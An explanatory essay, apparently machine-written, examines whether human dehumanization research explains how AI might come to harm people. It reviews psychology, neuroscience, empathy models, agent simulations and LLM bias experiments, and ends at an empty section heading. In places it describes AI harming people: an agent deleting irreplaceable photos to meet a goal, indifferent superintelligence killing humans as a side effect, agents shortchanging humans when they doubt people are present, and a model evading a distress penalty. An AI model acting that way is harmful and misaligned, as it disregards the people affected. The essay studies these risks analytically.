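# Limits of the human dehumanization analogy for AI systems

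## Dehumanization in people and the argument from it to AI

Dehumanization is seeing or treating a person as less than fully human, for example by denying that the person has a mind or feelings. Psychologists, philosophers and historians study it largely because it often accompanies cruelty. Slaveholders compared the people they owned to beasts, and genocidal governments have portrayed whole peoples as subhuman in their propaganda. A common explanation is that most people find it hard to hurt someone they recognize as a fellow human, and that seeing the victim as less than human removes that difficulty.

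If that explanation also applied to AI, a system that came to harm people would, like human perpetrators, first stop treating them as moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. The comparison could fail for at least three reasons. An AI model may have no automatic empathy to suppress. It has no ancestors that lived in rival groups. It might also lose its concern for people without any motive to do so, because the character it is acting as or the goal it is pursuing has changed. How much these differences matter depends on how dehumanization works in people, and researchers disagree about that too.

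### What dehumanization means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) divides definitions of the term into two groups. On the harms-based approach, dehumanizing someone means treating them in a way that damages their humanity, for instance by taking away their autonomy. On the psychological approach, it means thinking of them as less than human. The comparison with AI relies on the psychological sense because the comparison concerns a change inside the perpetrator that comes before the harm.

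Psychological accounts of dehumanization differ over whether humanity comes in degrees. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith thinks it does not, because dehumanizers attribute a subhuman essence to their victims, and a creature either has such an essence or lacks it. Social psychologists mostly treat dehumanization as a matter of degree. Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026) note in *A Process Account of Dehumanization* that a dehumanized person can keep some human qualities in the observer's eyes while losing others. The accounts most relevant to the comparison with AI all treat dehumanization as a matter of degree.

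The psychologist Nick Haslam, in *Dehumanization* (2006), proposed that people deny humanity to others in two ways. The first likens them to animals. People regard rationality, civility, refinement, maturity and moral sensibility as uniquely human, and they see someone who seems to lack these traits as coarse or childlike. The second likens them to machines or objects. People regard warmth, emotional responsiveness, openness, agency and depth as part of human nature, and they see someone who seems to lack these traits as cold and robotic. A trait can belong to one set and not the other. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?*, a popular account of this research, gives politeness as an example of a trait that is unique to humans but not part of their nature, and curiosity as an example of the reverse. Haslam treated dehumanization as an everyday social phenomenon that also occurs outside conflict,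 and the machine-like form can occur without hostility. For example, a doctor may think of a patient as a system of interacting parts. The researchers Haque and Waytz, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that this frees attention for the clinical problem.

Infrahumanization is a narrower idea, which the psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues developed around 2000. People think of some emotions, such as fear and pleasure, as common to humans and animals, and of others, such as guilt and nostalgia, as uniquely human. They infrahumanize outsiders (the outgroup) when they readily grant them fear and pleasure but reserve guilt and nostalgia, to some extent, for their own group (the ingroup). Leyens's team measured this indirectly. Some participants rated how uniquely human each emotion was, and in separate studies other participants rated how far members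 of various groups felt those emotions. The people rating the groups presumably did not know that their answers bore on anyone's humanity, so the method can detect a bias that few would state outright.

A third account considers only how people perceive minds. In 2007 the psychologist Heather Gray and colleagues found that people judge others' minds on two dimensions: agency, the capacity to plan and pursue goals, and experience, the capacity to feel. An observer can rate someone low on either or both. Nineteenth-century defenders of slavery described enslaved people as childlike, which denies agency, and as relatively insensitive to pain, which denies experience.

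However, denying a mind is different from failing to notice one, and Vaes and colleagues argue that people must detect a mind before they can attribute less of it. In four experiments that they review, participants with electrodes on their scalps watched a stream of human faces with an occasional doll-like face. An early brain wave, about 170 milliseconds after each picture, differed between human and doll-like faces regardless of which group the human faces came from. A later wave, which is larger the more an odd picture stands out, usually differed less when the human faces belonged to an outgroup. Studies of children also support the argument. Among three- to six-year-olds, only those who could already reason to some degree about other people's beliefs rated an outgroup as less human, although children disliked outgroups well before that. If this account is right, people dehumanize someone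 only after their brain has recognized a person, so a system that never recognized anyone as a person would not be dehumanizing in the same sense.

### The brain-imaging evidence

The idea that a person can look at someone without representing them as having a mind owes much to an experiment by Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske, reported in *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low* (2006). They started from a theory that people judge social groups by warmth (whether the group means well) and competence (whether it can act on its intentions). On this theory, groups stereotyped as low on both, such as homeless people and drug addicts, should provoke disgust, which people also feel toward objects. Harris and Fiske predicted that these groups might not significantly engage the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that reliably becomes active when people think about people.

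Ten Princeton undergraduates lay in a scanner and looked at 48 photographs of people from eight groups, with two groups for each combination of high or low warmth and competence. The groups were homeless people and drug addicts, elderly and disabled people, rich people and business professionals, and middle-class Americans and Olympic athletes. After each photograph, the student chose whether it had evoked pride, envy, pity or disgust. In a second study, twelve students did a similar task with pictures of objects, such as a sports car and an overflowing toilet.

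Three of the four kinds of photograph produced significant activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, relative to a screen showing only a small cross. Photographs of homeless people and drug addicts did not, but they did produce activity in the insula and the amygdala, a pattern consistent with disgust. Objects produced almost no activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, except for a small response to enviable objects. The students explained this response when they reported that a stack of money had made them think of its wealthy owner.

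Later summaries sometimes overstate this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the region as inactive when people view the disgust groups, but the figures in Harris and Fiske show only a weaker response. In the patch of tissue that all three other kinds of photograph had activated, the effect size for the disgust groups was 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.41 to 0.50 for the others. The analysis may exaggerate that gap because it selected the patch for its response to the other groups. The sample was tiny, and Harris and Fiske do not claim that social thinking is the region's only function, so a weak response there is an uncertain sign of what a person is or is not thinking. Nobody in the scanner harmed anyone or decided anything about the people in the pictures, so the experiment does not directly show whether a weak response leads to cruelty.

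The basic effect has held up, although the first study had only ten students. Harris and Fiske (2007), in *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC*, found it again, and the psychologist Anne Krendl replicated it independently in 2016. Its meaning is less clear. Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018), in *Denying Humanity*, point out that the medial prefrontal cortex also responds when people compare others with themselves, so a weak response to a homeless man may reflect the thought "he is unlike me" rather than a denial of his humanity. The photographs also differed in setting, and a street corner is less familiar to a student than a college dormitory. When Bruneau and colleagues asked participants to rate ten groups explicitly, activity in a comparable region correlated with how similar each group seemed to the participant, though only at a lenient statistical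 threshold. Ratings of how human the groups were correlated with activity in other regions, most clearly the left inferior frontal cortex.

The task also matters. In the 2007 experiment, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was higher when participants judged what food a person would like than when they guessed the person's age. Dricu, Schüpbach and colleagues (2020), in *Group membership dictates the neural correlates of social optimism biases*, asked 45 Swiss students how likely good and bad events were to happen to four fictional characters. Parts of the frontal and temporal lobes that Dricu and colleagues link to stereotyping and stored knowledge were more active for an alcoholic than for the other outgroup characters. Together, the scans make it plausible that people spontaneously think less about the minds of some strangers, but they give little reason to believe that people become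 unable to represent those minds. A simple question about food seems to partly restore the medial prefrontal response.

### Registering and weighing

Taking a person into account requires two steps, registering and weighing. Registering is representing that someone is a person who can be harmed. Weighing is letting that fact count in a decision. Suppose a driver who is late for work sees a pedestrian beside a deep puddle, knows she will get soaked, and does not slow down. This driver has registered her but given her no weight. A second driver, fiddling with the radio, never sees her and so does not register her. She gets equally wet in both cases, but a passenger who shouted "there's someone there" could help only with the second driver.

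Accounts of dehumanization differ on where the dehumanizer goes wrong. Some describe a mistake about what the victim feels, such as believing that the victim feels little pain. The philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter instead describes a failure to give those feelings moral weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that dehumanizers may know that their victims have feelings but fail to recognize that a victim's capacity to feel is "a factor that counts against his or her mistreatment".

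The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement is also mainly about weighing. Expecting to feel guilty keeps people from violating their moral standards, but Bandura proposed that they can selectively switch off this restraint without giving up the standards. They tell themselves that the act serves a higher purpose, give it a harmless name, pass the responsibility to a superior or spread it across a group, play down the damage, or blame the victim. Dehumanizing the victim is another technique, but several of the others don't change how the perpetrator sees the victim. For example, an official who signs an eviction order because "the decision came from above" can still vividly imagine the family on the pavement.

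Smith argues that the restraint is more automatic, an inhibition against killing other humans that operates without reflection, and that thinking of people as subhuman is one way for mass killers to disable it. He suggests that Heinrich Himmler favoured gas chambers partly because they reduced the face-to-face encounters that might have triggered the inhibition in camp guards. Other researchers add that killers can dehumanize their victims after the violence, to live with what they have done, and that people can dehumanize others simply to avoid the emotional strain of sympathy.

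### Language models, agents and personas

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit a huge amount of writing, much of it by people. They then train it further by rewarding some kinds of answers over others, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant.

AI developers use the word "agent" for a language model that can take actions. Software gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code. The model chooses an action, receives the result as new text and chooses the next, sometimes for hours without anyone checking each step. A chatbot's callous remark does damage only through the person who reads it, whereas an agent can delete files or send messages itself.

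A persona is the character that a language model is acting as. The training text contains many kinds of speakers, so a single model can write as a nurse or a swindler. Training the model as an assistant makes one persona the default but does not erase what the model would need to produce the others.

Registering and weighing apply to such systems without assuming that they feel anything. A model registers a person when its internal activity represents that there is someone who can be harmed, and its text may give evidence of this. It weighs the person when that representation affects what it does. For example, an agent instructed to free up disk space might write in its working notes that a folder holds a family's only photographs of a dead child, then delete the folder because the instructions call for space. The agent would have registered the family's loss but given it no weight.

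### The argument from people to AI

Spelled out, the argument has four premises, in which "agent" covers people as well as AI systems:

1. An agent normally registers the suffering of others, and this holds it back from harming them.
2. The agent gains a reason to harm someone, who may be a rival, an obstacle or a source of profit.
3. The reason conflicts with the restraint, and the agent gets past the conflict by ceasing to see the victim as a person.
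4. With the restraint gone, harm follows.

If all four premises hold for AI, a dangerous system would go through a stage in which it already had a lower view of people but had not yet hurt anyone. Developers could look for signs of that stage, perhaps contemptuous descriptions of people or internal activity that represents them less and less as persons. If any premise fails, harm could occur without this warning. The last premise is open to doubt even for humans, since some critics deny that dehumanization explains much of the harm people do. Differences between people and AI models cast doubt on the other three.

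Language models may lack automatic empathy, and that possibility counts against premise 1. A human bystander winces at a stranger's injury without deciding to, and this reaction is part of what makes cruelty hard. A language model may represent the injury accurately, having learned from countless descriptions of pain, and yet have no restraint beyond what its training happened to instil. The premise assumes that an agent that registers an injury also gives it weight, which is reasonable for most people most of the time but may be wrong for a model. An agent with no restraint to overcome would also not need to lower its view of the victim to harm them.

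Language models have no ingroup history, which counts against premise 3. One evolutionary hypothesis that Vaes and colleagues review holds that selection made humans more sociable, and that the ability to read other minds developed to support cooperation within the group. Cooperating with everyone would have been a disadvantage, because strangers are less likely to return a favour, so this ability came with a readiness to see people who seemed too different as less than fully human. On that hypothesis, humans inherit a tendency to move from conflict to contempt. A language model doesn't inherit this tendency, but it learns from the writings of people who do, so the premise might still hold for it indirectly.

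Loss of concern without a motive counts against premise 2, and it also changes the order of events. In the human case, the reason to harm comes first and leads to motivated derogation, in which people lower their view of a victim because doing so makes harming or ignoring them easier. A model's concern for people might lapse without any such motive. A model that slips into the persona of a cruel character has no grievance against the person it is talking to, and an agent hundreds of steps into a task may stop taking bystanders into account because its goal doesn't refer to them. People can also lose concern without a motive. Haque and Waytz attribute some of the dehumanization in hospitals to practices that are unnecessary for good care and cause dehumanization only incidentally, as when illness leaves a patient passive and the staff come to see someone less than fully human.

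## The view that AI has no empathy to switch off

Some writers expect a dangerous AI to have no reluctance to hurt people, and so no need to think less of them first.

### Harm without hatred

The best-known version of this idea comes from a chapter by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He imagined an AI that thinks far faster than people and can build machines molecule by molecule, so that it can rearrange matter on an enormous scale to suit its goal. He wrote that it would neither hate people nor love them, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

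An AI that doesn't care about people might still kill them while pursuing other goals, even if it has no reason to go out of its way to do so. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the living world is full of energy the AI could use. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, made a similar point on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025. If AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, he said, "we tend to die as a side effect". Similarly, a company that drains a marsh to build a car park kills the frogs, though nobody there has to dislike frogs or convince themselves that frogs feel nothing.

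An AI without empathy fails to weigh people's interests, though it may register people better than most humans do because it has to predict how they will react to its plans. Developers who searched its reasoning for contempt would find none, and its view of people could remain unchanged from the day it was switched on to the day it harmed them.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that an AI that learned from human writing might care about people a little, and that a little care from a very powerful system could be enough. They doubt that an AI would adopt preferences just because its training text mentions them. People do something like that, but perhaps only because of peer pressure and a tribal past. Even an AI that picked up a slight preference for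 "free people getting what they want" could satisfy it disastrously. It might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might also keep humans but alter them to its taste, much as a conservationist might remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature. They offer these as examples, not predictions. In each one, the AI has some concern for people, but the wrong kind, and again it has no need to dehumanize anyone.

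These arguments describe what an indifferent AI would do more convincingly than they show that AI will be indifferent. They also depend on how powerful the AI is. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have a selfish reason to keep them alive, even if it were indifferent to them.

The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano gave a reason to expect AI to lack concern for others in a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* essay, "Without Consciousness, AIs Will Be Sociopaths". His attention schema theory holds that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, and that this model is why people believe they have inner experience. He links the model to the ability to understand other minds, so a machine without one would be poorly equipped to recognize that anyone else has a mind. He therefore proposed testing whether a computer can tell if it is talking to a human or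 to another computer. Futurism reported his view that "a sociopathic machine that can make consequential decisions would be powerfully dangerous", although he regarded the chatbots of the time as essentially toys. In a later PRISM interview, *Michael Graziano*, he still held that developers are building sociopathic machines. He thought language models had some of the necessary pieces but lacked the stable, automatic self-models that people have.

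Graziano and Yudkowsky disagree about the remedy. If AI is dangerous because it registers minds poorly, a better model of minds should make it more cooperative, as Graziano hopes. The AI Yudkowsky describes would use that model to get its way more efficiently. Human sociopaths are a problem for Graziano's argument because they are presumably conscious, and some understand other people well enough to exploit them. So even if consciousness is necessary for concern, it can't be sufficient. Experiments give some evidence on whether language models can also understand people without being concerned for them.

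### How sympathy can reward looking away

In *Social drives 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) gives an account of human sympathy that complicates the obvious remedy for an AI that lacks it, which is to build some in. He thinks the brain learns partly by reinforcement. An internal signal, called reward, marks some thoughts and situations as good and others as bad, and the brain learns to seek the good ones. Pain produces negative reward, and eating when hungry produces positive reward. Byrnes proposes that evolution also gave people what he calls sympathy reward, which makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant.

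Byrnes had described a possible mechanism a year earlier, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Simple detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and switch on a flag that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". Learning extends the flag to people who are not in the room. When the flag comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily sensations, so any feelings it represents then are likely to be the other person's. A friend-or-enemy setting determines whether the other person's distress feels bad or good. The strength of the reaction depends on a burst of arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake with this person. Byrnes is sure about the detectors and the learning that extends them, but he calls the circuit as a whole speculative and oversimplified at best. He has no particular idea where in the brain the flag would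 be.

A thought alone can set off sympathy reward. Byrnes explains why with the example of a spider. Believing that a spider is nearby feels bad even when the spider is out of sight. If only the sight of it felt bad, a frightened person could solve the problem by closing their eyes. In the same way, people can feel for a friend who is suffering far away. But this also means that their sympathy depends on how they believe the friend is doing, and that belief may be wrong.

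Suppose a warehouse manager sets a packing speed that injures a worker's back. Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail, and all of them could apply to the manager:

1. He never thinks about her.
2. He thinks about her, but not as a person. To him she is a number on a screen or a slow machine.
3. He sees her as an enemy, perhaps because she complained about him, and her pain feels satisfying.
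4. He sees her as unimportant, which weakens his sympathy without removing it.
5. He thinks she is fine.

A manager may neglect a worker's injured back for several reasons, but only failing to see her as a person is dehumanization in the narrow sense. A manager may also never think about her, or may recognize her as a person but believe she is fine. One who regards her as an enemy or as unimportant may know exactly how much her back hurts but give her pain too little weight.

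The account is more troubling when the manager does feel sympathy. The worker's pain is now unpleasant for him, and he can end that feeling by slowing the line. But any of the five failures would also end or reduce it, and most would be easier for him. He can stay away from the packing floor, or tell himself that she exaggerates or was always a troublemaker. Because these thoughts bring relief, sympathy reward reinforces them. Byrnes says the real puzzle is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate, because others would admire it, and that anxiety can hold their attention on a problem against their will. Love and a general drive to be with other people may also help.

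Psychologists have found evidence of a similar motive. *The Emotional Cost of Humanity* (Cameron, Harris and Payne, 2016) proposed that people sometimes deny others a mind to avoid the emotional strain of helping them, even with no wish to hurt them and no past cruelty to excuse. Lasana Harris also ran the brain scans of students looking at homeless people. A Street Roots article about his work (2019) included a quote saying that dehumanization becomes "a kind of emotion regulation strategy".

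In the first experiment described in the University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* (2016), 173 participants read about a homeless black man who needed help with everyday activities. One group read that he was homeless because of a drug addiction, the other because of an illness he couldn't control. The researchers told everyone to expect a video of his appeal for help, and warned that earlier viewers had found it intense and distressing. Participants expected helping the addicted man to be more exhausting, and they rated him lower on traits such as self-control, morality, fear and pain. The expected exhaustion statistically accounted for part of the difference in those ratings.

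In the second experiment, the researchers told half of the 405 participants that empathizing with the man would be inspiring and rewarding, and the other half that it would be exhausting. Only participants who expected exhaustion attributed less of a mind to the addicted man than to the ill one. The promise of a reward removed this gap, but Daryl Cameron, the lead author, cautioned that it did not make people more likely to humanize the addicted man.

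The second experiment is the stronger evidence because the researchers controlled what participants expected to feel. It supports the claim that people dehumanize more when they expect sympathy to be draining. But the participants rated a man in a story, and their ratings don't show whether they would have walked past him. The results also don't show that seeing less of a mind in him made anyone feel better, and on Byrnes's account people learn the habit only if it does.

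### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how sympathy can create a reason to dehumanize. An agent can gain 10 units by harming someone, and its payoff is

Payoff = 10 − k × p × 15

where k is the strength of its sympathy and p is how fully it sees the victim as a person, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). If it refrains, it gets 0. It can also lower p from 1 to 0.5 before acting, perhaps by dwelling on the victim's faults, but this effort costs 1 unit.

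| Agent | What it does | Payoff as the agent counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic (k = 1) | Harms while seeing a full person | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Sympathetic (k = 1) | Lowers p to 0.5, then harms | 10 − 7.5 − 1 = +1.5 |
| Without sympathy (k = 0) | Harms while seeing a full person | 10 |
| Without sympathy (k = 0) | Lowers p to 0.5, then harms | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Judges by forecast of real suffering (k = 1) | Lowers p to 0.5, then harms | 10 − 15 − 1 = −6 |

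The sympathetic agent refrains as long as it has to see the victim as a full person, since 0 is better than −5. Once it can lower its view of the victim, harming becomes the better option. This is motivated derogation, in the same order as in the argument from people to AI. The agent without sympathy harms straight away. Lowering p would leave it one unit worse off, so it has no reason to think less of its victim.

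More sympathy does not always mean more protection in this example. An agent with k = 0.5 would harm the victim even while seeing a full person, because 10 − 7.5 leaves 2.5. It would still lower p first, since that raises its payoff to 5.25. An agent with k above 1.2 refrains, because even halving p does not make the harm worthwhile. Derogation changes the outcome only when k is between about 0.67 and 1.2, where the agent would otherwise have refrained. The exact limits depend on the invented numbers, and an agent that could lower p further would do harm even with stronger sympathy.

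The agent in the last row differs because it uses its current beliefs, before it has changed them, to judge how much the victim will really suffer. It knows that the victim will feel just as much pain after it has talked itself into caring less. Lowering p would therefore reduce its payoff from −5 to −6, so it refrains. People sometimes reason this way. A mother whose son is missing would probably refuse a pill that made her believe he was safe, even though it would end her distress, because she wants him to actually be safe.

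So if developers gave AI the kind of sympathy that Byrnes describes, they might also give it a motive to evade that sympathy. An AI without sympathy would lack this motive, but it would also lack the restraint that sympathy provides. Developers would want something closer to the mother's concern, which is for her son rather than for her own feelings about him. This may be hard to achieve. Suppose a developer could detect when a language model's internal activity represented someone in distress, and penalized the model for it during training. The model could avoid the penalty by causing less distress or by representing distress less clearly, and training might favour whichever change was easier.

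The account applies less directly to such models because Byrnes is writing about brains, which keep learning. A person can be rewarded for looking away today and look away more readily tomorrow. Developers often leave a language model's weights fixed after training, so the model cannot pick up the habit this way while people use it. It might still have acquired the habit during training or worked out a convenient excuse in its written reasoning. Some incidents in 2026 look a little like that kind of excuse.

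### Whether empathy would arise by itself

This view assumes that an AI lacks empathy unless someone adds it, which Beren Millidge disputes in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). He argues that a basic form of empathy is a by-product of the way mammals learn, and that some AI systems might acquire it for the same reason.

Millidge argues that the brain receives only a few simple rewards, such as pain or the taste of food, but can represent an enormous number of situations, most of which it has never experienced. It therefore learns to estimate how rewarding a new situation would be from its resemblance to familiar ones, using what he calls a learned reward model. The brain also saves effort by using many of the same concepts for itself and for others. Storing "pain when I feel it" and "pain when you feel it" as separate ideas would take at least twice the space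 and experience. As a result, another person's pain resembles one's own inside the brain, and the reward model rates it as somewhat bad. An agent with purely selfish rewards could therefore come to dislike the suffering of others by a kind of mistake.

Millidge predicts that empathy should be stronger toward creatures that resemble the observer, and he thinks observation bears this out. He also cites rats, which will not pull a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock. Evolution and experience can then strengthen or suppress this basic response. He describes a brain-recording study in which the brains of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents first reacted to the pain of both groups, before a slower process damped the reaction to the other side. In his view, mass killing seems to require a long period of dehumanization beforehand, probably because the killers have a natural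 response to suppress.

Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that if empathy arose only because feelings about our own experiences spill over to similar experiences in others, it would disappear early in life. A child who loves tofu might expect to love feta because they look alike, but after tasting feta, the child learns to separate the two. Eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are also similar in some ways, but only eating it fills the stomach. If the brain predicts a reward whenever the friend eats, and no reward arrives, it treats the prediction as an error and corrects it. Adults do have empathy, so evolution must have added something that creates it or protects it from correction.

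He concedes that the concepts still overlap. Thinking about Ahmed's happiness and feeling happy oneself will always involve some of the same brain cells. He thinks this overlap helps people understand each other but doesn't make them care, although evolution may have used it as part of a mechanism that does.

In the discussion below his essay, Millidge concedes that strong optimization would probably remove the effect, and that people often become less empathetic with age and repeated exposure. He now hopes, more modestly, that a weak natural tendency to respond to others might give developers something to build on, provided that they find it and strengthen it during training. This position is more defensible than his original one, but it means that developers can't count on empathy appearing and surviving without their help.

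Neither argument applies neatly to a language model, which has no stomach or nerves. Its rewards depend on what its developers chose to measure, so it may have no selfish pleasure or pain that could extend to people. One commenter on Millidge's essay worried that without shared bodily experience, an AI would develop separate ways of representing humans and itself. Millidge accepts that an AI's very different body counts against his hope, but he thinks training on human text might bring its representations of human experience and of itself closer together. If he is right, such an AI would have some restraint to overcome before harming people and might learn to suppress it as people do, whereas if Byrnes is right, an AI that nobody had given sympathy would have little to suppress.

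### Linking one agent's state to another's

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested in simulation what it takes for one simple agent to help another. The agents were small programs that each had to keep an energy level close to a target, as an animal must keep itself fed. They learned by reinforcement, earning reward when their energy moved closer to the target.

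The simplest version copies an experiment in which one monkey has food and a second monkey, behind a mesh, has none. One agent, the Possessor, controls the food. At each step it can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores its partner's. An agent with high energy has a one-in-ten chance of falling to low energy at each step, and stays low until it eats. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, so the pair can last only if the Possessor shares.

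Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. The first could detect only its own energy, and only that energy counted toward its need. The second could also see its partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. The third could not see the partner's energy, but the partner's need counted toward its own at half weight, which they call affective empathy. The fourth had both. Only the two Possessors with affective empathy learned to keep both agents alive. Cognitive empathy alone made almost no difference, but it helped when combined with affective empathy. The Possessor with both passed food when the partner's energy was low, whereas the one with only affective empathy kept handing over food more or less regardless of the partner's energy.

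The pattern was the same in a short corridor, where the Possessor had to carry food to its partner, and in an open field, where accidents sometimes left one agent unable to move. In one open-field run, an agent with affective empathy fetched food for a partner that had run out of energy, and the partner could move again.

The result is not very surprising, because Yoshida and Man wrote the partner's need into the reward of the agents that shared. They also showed beforehand that a Possessor concerned only with its own energy always does best by eating. The experiment therefore doesn't show that empathy emerges in AI, and the agents are far simpler than a language model. But it cleanly separates registering another's need from weighing it. An agent can have exact information about that need and do nothing with it, because nothing in its reward depends on it.

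A further experiment is closer to the human situation, in which nobody can read another person's state directly. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned how its own expressions matched its energy level, then used this to read its partner's expressions. In the corridor, pairs lasted about 350 steps when the Possessor could read its partner but had no stake in it. They lasted about 2,150 steps when it had a stake, and between 2,600 and 2,800 when it also used the reading to decide what to do. Unexpectedly, even a Possessor that had never learned to read expressions kept its partner alive longer than one with no stake, though less reliably than one that had learned. Yoshida and Man suspect that this has to do with how the corridor version represents energy, but leave the question open.

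Once the Possessor has to estimate its partner's need, it could in principle escape in the way Byrnes describes. An agent that suffers whenever it reads distress in its partner would be better off misreading that distress. Yoshida and Man's agents had little opportunity to do this, because the part that read expressions was trained only for accuracy and received no reward for concluding that the partner was well. An AI that cared about real people would also have to estimate how they were doing. Its sympathy would be only as reliable as those estimates, and developers would have to keep the AI's preference for good news from biasing the estimates.

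Man also co-wrote *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023) with Leonardo Christov-Moore and others, who proposed a similar route to artificial empathy. They worried that developers were giving machines the cognitive side of empathy without the affective side, which is roughly the profile of a sociopath. They proposed making an artificial agent vulnerable, with something like a body that it has to keep in working order, so that the distress of others could affect it as its own would. This addresses indifference directly, but it also gives the machine a stake in its own survival. In Yoshida and Man's formula, the partner's need counts half as much as the agent's own, so if both were equally hungry and there was food for only one, the agent would have reason to feed itself first.

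## The view that models absorb human group bias

On one view, a language model can learn to divide the world into "us" and "them" from human text, even without its own history of group rivalry. It might then apply that division to people and overcome any reluctance to harm them by ceasing to see them as persons, as the third premise of the argument from people to AI requires.

War memoirs, campaign speeches and football reports tend to describe the writer's own side more kindly than the other side. A model that predicts such texts well has to continue a sentence about "our boys" differently from one about "the enemy". The same pattern could influence a decision, such as which of two customers gets a refund, if something in the situation resembles two opposing sides.

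### Bias between human groups

Tiancheng Hu and colleagues found in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2025) that models favour an ingroup much as people do. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025), Hou, Daumé and Rudinger note that a prompt as short as "We are" may bring out this favouritism, and they test whether it extends to judgments of what other people feel.

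Hou and colleagues gave a model an identity with a one-line instruction, such as "You are a white person". The model then read about an event in someone else's life, such as feeling sad after dozens of job rejections, and rated the strength of that person's feeling from 0 to 100. The 6,050 events came from a collection of people's own accounts. The study varied the model's assigned identity and that of the person in the story across four racial or ethnic groups, 21 nationalities and five religions.

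The three smaller models tended to rate feelings as stronger when the two identities matched. The gap was widest in Llama-3.1-8B, at 1.7 to 2.4 standard deviations in the basic version of the task. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, it was 0.7 for race and 0.3 for nationality, with no clear gap for religion. These standard deviations measure the spread among average ratings, so a gap of two may be only a few points on the 0 to 100 scale.

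The pattern resembles infrahumanization in that the model attributes less feeling to outsiders, though Hou and colleagues did not single out the emotions that people regard as uniquely human. It is also unclear whose bias the ratings reflect. A model told to be a white person may be predicting how such a person would answer, much as a novelist can write a convincing bigot without being one. Either way, the experiment shows that the model can produce an empathy gap, but not that a model acting as an AI assistant would apply the gap to humans in general.

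### Two groups of agents

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the division between AI and humans more directly. They adapted an experiment by the psychologist Henri Tajfel, who found in 1970 that people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary.

Wang and colleagues created 64 agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent played a pupil at the same boarding school, with a name, interests and a personality. The study had two versions. In the first, the researchers split the agents at random into two equal groups. In the second, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that everyone in the other group was human. No people took part in either version.

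In each trial, an agent divided points between two others, never itself, and knew only which group each belonged to. It chose one of 13 columns in a table of payoffs. Column 7 gave both recipients the same number of points. Lower columns favoured the first recipient at the second one's expense, and higher columns did the reverse. When the two recipients came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group, so choosing a column below 7 showed favouritism towards that group.

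The researchers used three payoff tables, which differed in how much favouring one recipient reduced the other's payoff. In the "equal-penalty" table, one recipient lost a point for each point the other gained, so moving from column 7 to column 1 changed the payoffs from 12 each to 18 and 6. In the "double-penalty" table, the loss was about twice the gain, and the same move changed the payoffs from 0 each to 12 and −21. In the "half-penalty" table, the loss was generally smaller than the gain, and the move changed the payoffs from −2 each to 19 and −14.

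As a baseline, the agents also divided points between two members of their own group and between two outsiders. Their average choices in these trials stayed close to the middle, between columns 6.5 and 7.2 in the conditions below. The averages for one insider and one outsider were as follows:

| Payoff table | Both groups are agents | Agents believe the other group is human | Agents strongly doubt that the other group is human |
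|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.02 |
| Equal-penalty | 4.17 | 6.72 | 2.88 |
| Half-penalty | 2.84 | 6.95 | 2.22 |

Agents favoured their own group in all three tables when the other group also consisted of agents. The double-penalty result is the strongest evidence, because favouritism there did more harm than good. The average choice in that table was close to column 5, which gave the insider 4 points and took 5 from the outsider. The agents showed the most favouritism in the half-penalty table, where it did less harm. One agent, Student 32, chose column 7 for two classmates and again for two outsiders, citing fairness both times. For one classmate and one outsider, it chose column 1 and explained, "I want to support my own group member the most."

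The favouritism disappeared when the agents believed the other group was human. It returned when the researchers led them to doubt this. Mild doubt produced a small bias, with averages between 6.16 and 6.53, which faded in later rounds as the agents seemed to reconsider. The bias lasted under strong doubt, and in two of the three tables it was larger than the bias between two groups of agents.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has absorbed a general habit of favouring its own side from human text, and has separately learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which restrains the habit only while the agent believes that a human is there. This fits the results, but so does a simpler explanation. The agents were playing schoolchildren, and a schoolchild might regard humans as its own kind, in which case the favouritism would have disappeared because the humans no longer counted as outsiders.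 The instructions also told each agent that its own outcome depended on how others divided their points, so some favouritism may have reflected hope of a return favour.

In the milder condition, the researchers went beyond raising doubt and told the agents that no real people were taking part. An agent that shortchanged a "human" there did not necessarily believe it was hurting anyone. The result is therefore better evidence that protection for humans depends on agents believing real people are involved than that agents are hostile to people.

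### Wrong answers from AI and human peers

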